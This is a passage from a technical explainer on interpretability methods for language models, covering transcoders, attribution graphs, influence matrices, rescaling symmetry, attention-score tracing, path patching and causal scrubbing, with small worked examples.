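$$\mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}})+b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Training minimizes the squared difference from the MLP's output plus a penalty on the hidden units' activations, so only a few units are on for any token. Each hidden unit is a feature. Its encoder vector $e$, a row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, determines when it switches on, and its decoder vector $d$, a column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, is what it adds to the residual stream.

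Now take a feature $s$ in one layer and a feature $t$ in a later layer at the same position. Because the residual stream is a sum of everything written to it, the direct contribution of $s$ to the pre-activation of $t$ is

$$a_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t),$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$. The activation depends on the input, while the dot product is a fixed weight. With neurons in between, no such fixed weight exists, because their gates change the connection from one input to the next.

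In a small example, the residual stream has two dimensions and there are no biases. In the first layer, feature $A$ has encoder $(1,1)$ and decoder $(2,-1)$, and feature $B$ has encoder $(1,-1)$ and decoder $(1,1)$. In the second layer, feature $C$ has encoder $(1,1)$. The table lists everything that reaches $C$ for two embeddings.

| Source | Fixed weight to $C$ | Contribution at (1, 2) | Contribution at (2, 1) |
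|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, directly | | 3 | 3 |
| Feature $A$ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Feature $B$ | 2 | off | 2 |
| Pre-activation of $C$ | | 6 | 8 |

Feature $A$ has activation 3 for both inputs, and this activation is a sum over everything that reaches $A$. Substituting one sum into another, layer by layer, gives the ReLU path formula with features as the hidden units. The path value is the product of the dot products along a path, and the path activity is the product of the gates of its features. Dunefsky and colleagues use the same algebra but do not refer to the older formula.

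Paths can also change position through attention heads. If a head attends from position $i$ to position $j$ with weight $A_{ij}$, the contribution of position $j$ to feature $t$ at position $i$ is

$$A_{ij}\;\big(W_{OV}^\top e_t\big)\cdot x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream that the head reads. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, keep its largest contributions, and repeat the step for each source they kept.

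"Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits" tests the method on features whose triggering text the researchers had not seen. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the paths led back to semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years, so the researchers guessed that it responded to semicolons in lists of academic citations. The texts that activated the feature most strongly confirmed their guess. In a separate comparison using a 410-million-parameter model, they could interpret 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 features from a sparse autoencoder, a similar network that reconstructs a layer's activity instead of imitating its computation.

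Another test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", after which GPT-2 small favours later years. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only some of the transcoder features or neurons for one important MLP layer and removed the rest. A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the original performance, but it took many more neurons to do the same. The transcoder never recovered all of the performance, and adding the 24th feature in their ranking reduced it sharply.

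Using transcoder features instead of neurons thus answers the objection about neurons, but the sum over paths is then exact only for the transcoder, which approximates the model.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to a small 18-layer model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. A feature's activation is 0 below a threshold and equals its pre-activation above it, so each gate is still 0 or 1.

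These features can replace all the MLP layers when the model is run. With 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. The test prompts were ones the original answered correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. For Haiku, 30 million features gave an error of 21.7%, with 235 active per token.

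To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part of each MLP output back as a constant, called an error node, and freeze the attention weights and normalization factors. The resulting local replacement model returns exactly the original output because the error nodes make up any difference, however large.

The model's computation on the prompt then becomes an attribution graph. Its nodes are tokens, active features, error nodes and output logits, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

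$$a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad w_{s\to t}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{p}\;e_t^\top\,\pi_p\,d_s^{(\ell)} .$$

Here $d_s^{(\ell)}$ is the vector $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $p$ runs over all paths from that output to $t$ through attention heads and skip connections. The matrix $\pi_p$ is a product with one factor per step: the identity for a skip, and the attention weight times the OV matrix for a head. The product also includes fixed normalization factors. The edges into a feature sum to its pre-activation. The table compares these parts with those of a ReLU network.

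| | ReLU network | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Hidden units | Features |
| Link between two units | One weight | Decoder, OV matrices along the way, and encoder |
| Path activity | Gates of 0 or 1 | Feature gates, attention weights and normalization factors |
| Paths start at | Inputs and biases | Tokens and error nodes |

Apart from normalization, a link's weight $w_{s\to t}$ is the same for all prompts only if the link contains no attention heads. Otherwise, the weight includes the prompt's attention weights, so it mixes path value with path activity.

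In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main routes to the answer, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote that word's initial. Suppressing the features for one word also suppressed the features for its initial, as expected from the graph. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations.

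### Counting influence over many steps

Even for short prompts, a graph can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide the edges into each node by their total. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

The term $A^k$ sums the products of edge weights over all paths of $k$ steps, so $B$ covers paths of every length.

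This calculation is closely related to the one-pass computation of the L1 path-norm, restricted to features active on one prompt, although Ameisen and colleagues do not mention path-norms. The normalization is the same as in Barron and Klusowski's proof, where the absolute weights into each unit sum to 1 and are treated as probabilities. A node's influence on an output is therefore the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through that node.

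Every such walk ends at a token or an error node. Ameisen and colleagues call the probability of ending at a token the replacement score, which measures how much of the output can be traced through features all the way back to the prompt. Their completeness score gives partial credit, because it measures only how much of the input to influential nodes comes from something other than an error node. For representative graphs from 10 million features, the scores were as follows.

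| Features | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| A separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Like path-norms, these scores ignore cancellation. If a feature receives 10 from one source and −9 from another, the two get 53% and 47% of the influence, although together they raise the feature's input by only 1. The scores also can't show whether the original model uses the same mechanism.

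Ameisen and colleagues found that the influence of one feature on a later one had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier feature. They also made equivalent changes in the original and local replacement models. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences compounded over further layers. The effects differed most in size, and the researchers suspect that the fixed normalization factors are one reason. The frozen map of a normalized vector has the same problem, since its output keeps growing as the vector grows.

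### Edge weights and rescaling

Transcoder features have the same rescaling symmetry as ordinary ReLU units. Multiplying a feature's encoder, bias and any threshold by $c > 0$ and dividing its decoder by $c$ leaves the transcoder's function unchanged. This matters for anyone who ranks connections by size. The papers on transcoders do not discuss the symmetry in these terms, but its consequences follow from their formulas.

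In the small example, let $c=10$ for feature $A$. Its fixed weight to $C$ falls from 1 to 0.1 and its activation rises from 3 to 30, so their product, the edge, is still 3. But rescaling the target $C$ by 10 would multiply all the edges into $C$ by 10. Edges can therefore be compared only if they go into the same feature. Dividing the edges into each feature by that feature's total input removes this dependence, so rescaling hidden features doesn't change the influence matrix.

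Fixed weights by themselves are the least reliable. They also suffer from what Ameisen and colleagues call interference. Since all features share the residual stream, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest weights led to apparently unrelated features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight $V_{st}$ by a measure of joint activity,

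$$\frac{\mathbb E[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb E[a_t]}\;V_{st},$$

and many more of the top connections then made sense. This is close to the suggestion by Gonon and colleagues to weight paths by how often they are active. It also cancels any rescaling of the source, though not of the target. The measure has its own weakness, because it can give a high rank to a tiny weight between features that are often active together, and it handles inhibition poorly.

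Training can also depend on scale. Dunefsky and colleagues penalize only the activations, so unless something fixes the decoders' lengths, shrinking the encoders and enlarging the decoders by the same factor lowers the penalty without changing the output. Ameisen and colleagues penalize a function of the product of each activation and its decoder's length, which rescaling does not change.

### Explaining the gates themselves

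Image classifiers retrained with their learned gates frozen could often recover most of their accuracy with new weights. If language models are similar, an explanation that treats the gates as given leaves out much of what the model has learned. This is an analogy, since the evidence comes from small classifiers, but attribution graphs do fail in the way it suggests.

The graphs explain some gates. A feature is on when its pre-activation exceeds its threshold, and the edges into the feature show where that pre-activation came from. But the graph normally omits features that are off, along with whatever switched them off. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and that features for familiar people and things suppress them. Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the features for being unable to answer are off, and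 those features never appear in the graph.

Freezing the attention weights leaves a larger gap. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why any head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues write that this limitation makes their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. Their perturbation experiments on such circuits also keep attention fixed, so they can't detect effects that come from changes in attention.

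Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to attention scores. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, with activations $a_k$ and vectors $v_k$. A head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{k,l} a_k(i)\,a_l(j)\;v_k^\top W_{QK}\,v_l ,$$

plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each term is an interaction between one feature at the attending position and one at the attended position. With 200 active features at each, there are 40,000 such terms for a single head. Rescaling a feature changes its activation and its vector in opposite ways, so the terms stay the same.

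We also need to know which heads matter for an edge. The number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream to place features at every layer, so that an edge never passes through more than one attention layer. They can then divide the attention part of the edge among that layer's heads. However, the features no longer bridge the MLP layers. Connections through those layers are linear only locally and depend on the prompt, so the method loses the fixed weights that transcoders provided.

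For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads responded to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the attended position in a few percent of the heads made the model guess generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of all other heads, they got the same effect by intervening on fewer than half as many heads. They suspect that without freezing, other heads start attending to compensate.

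They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others if they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features that these heads used for their scores changed the answer from yes to no.

These sums explain scores, but attention weights depend on how the scores at different positions compare. A term that adds the same amount at every attended position doesn't change the weights, because the softmax cancels it. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

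### Trees and shared graphs

Another way to separate paths keeps all the nonlinearities. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, copy every component whose output several others use, until each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Their example is a network with two layers and skip connections:

$$G(x)=f_1\big(f_0(x)+x\big)+f_0(x)+x .$$

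It has four paths, so the tree-shaped version takes four inputs:

$$G_T(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4)=f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_4\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_2 .$$

If all four copies of the input are equal, $G_T$ returns $G(x)$. We can test whether a path matters by changing only its copy. This works for any functions $f_0$ and $f_1$, even though the output does not split into four separate terms.

The test differs from following a path with frozen gates. Let $f_1$ be a ReLU and $f_0(x)=-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. At $x=3$, $f_1$ receives $-6+3=-3$ and is off, so the output is $-3$. Changing only $x_3$ to 1 gives $f_1$ the input $-2+3=1$, which switches it on and raises the output to $-2$. With the gates frozen at their values for $x=3$, this path has activity 0, so changing $x_3$ would have no effect.

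Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In that account, a previous-token head records at each position which token came before it. The induction head then attends to an earlier position where the recorded token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. They kept only the corresponding paths and replaced the inputs of all other paths into the induction heads with unrelated text. On a scale where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the heads, the account explained 28.2% of their effect, so much of what these heads do depends on other paths.

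Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* uses the same kind of tree to test broader hypotheses. A hypothesis states what certain parts of a model compute and which inputs they need. The method replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies this should make no difference, and measures whether the model still performs as well. Researchers may first rewrite the model, as long as its outputs on the dataset stay the same. The appendix lists duplicating a component as a common rewrite when different paths use its output differently.

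Neyshabur and colleagues unfolded ReLU networks into trees in the same way, preserving the function and the path-norm. Preserving both does not guarantee that the tree works like the original. In the eight-path network, $u_2$ feeds both $v_1$ and $v_2$. At $(2,1)$ the output is −3, and deleting $u_2$ changes it to 3. In the tree, $u_2$ has two copies, and deleting only the one that feeds $v_1$ gives 0. The copies can be changed separately, but in the original network any change to $u_2$ affects both routes.

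A test that compares only outputs may miss such differences. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports that causal scrubbing can't distinguish hypotheses that compute the same function. It can also accept a false hypothesis if the replacements improve performance on some inputs and harm it on others by the same amount.

Cross-layer transcoders can also change the mechanism. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced these with features in the first layer that write directly to later layers. Ameisen and colleagues value the shorter graph because it is easier to read. But the longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits it.
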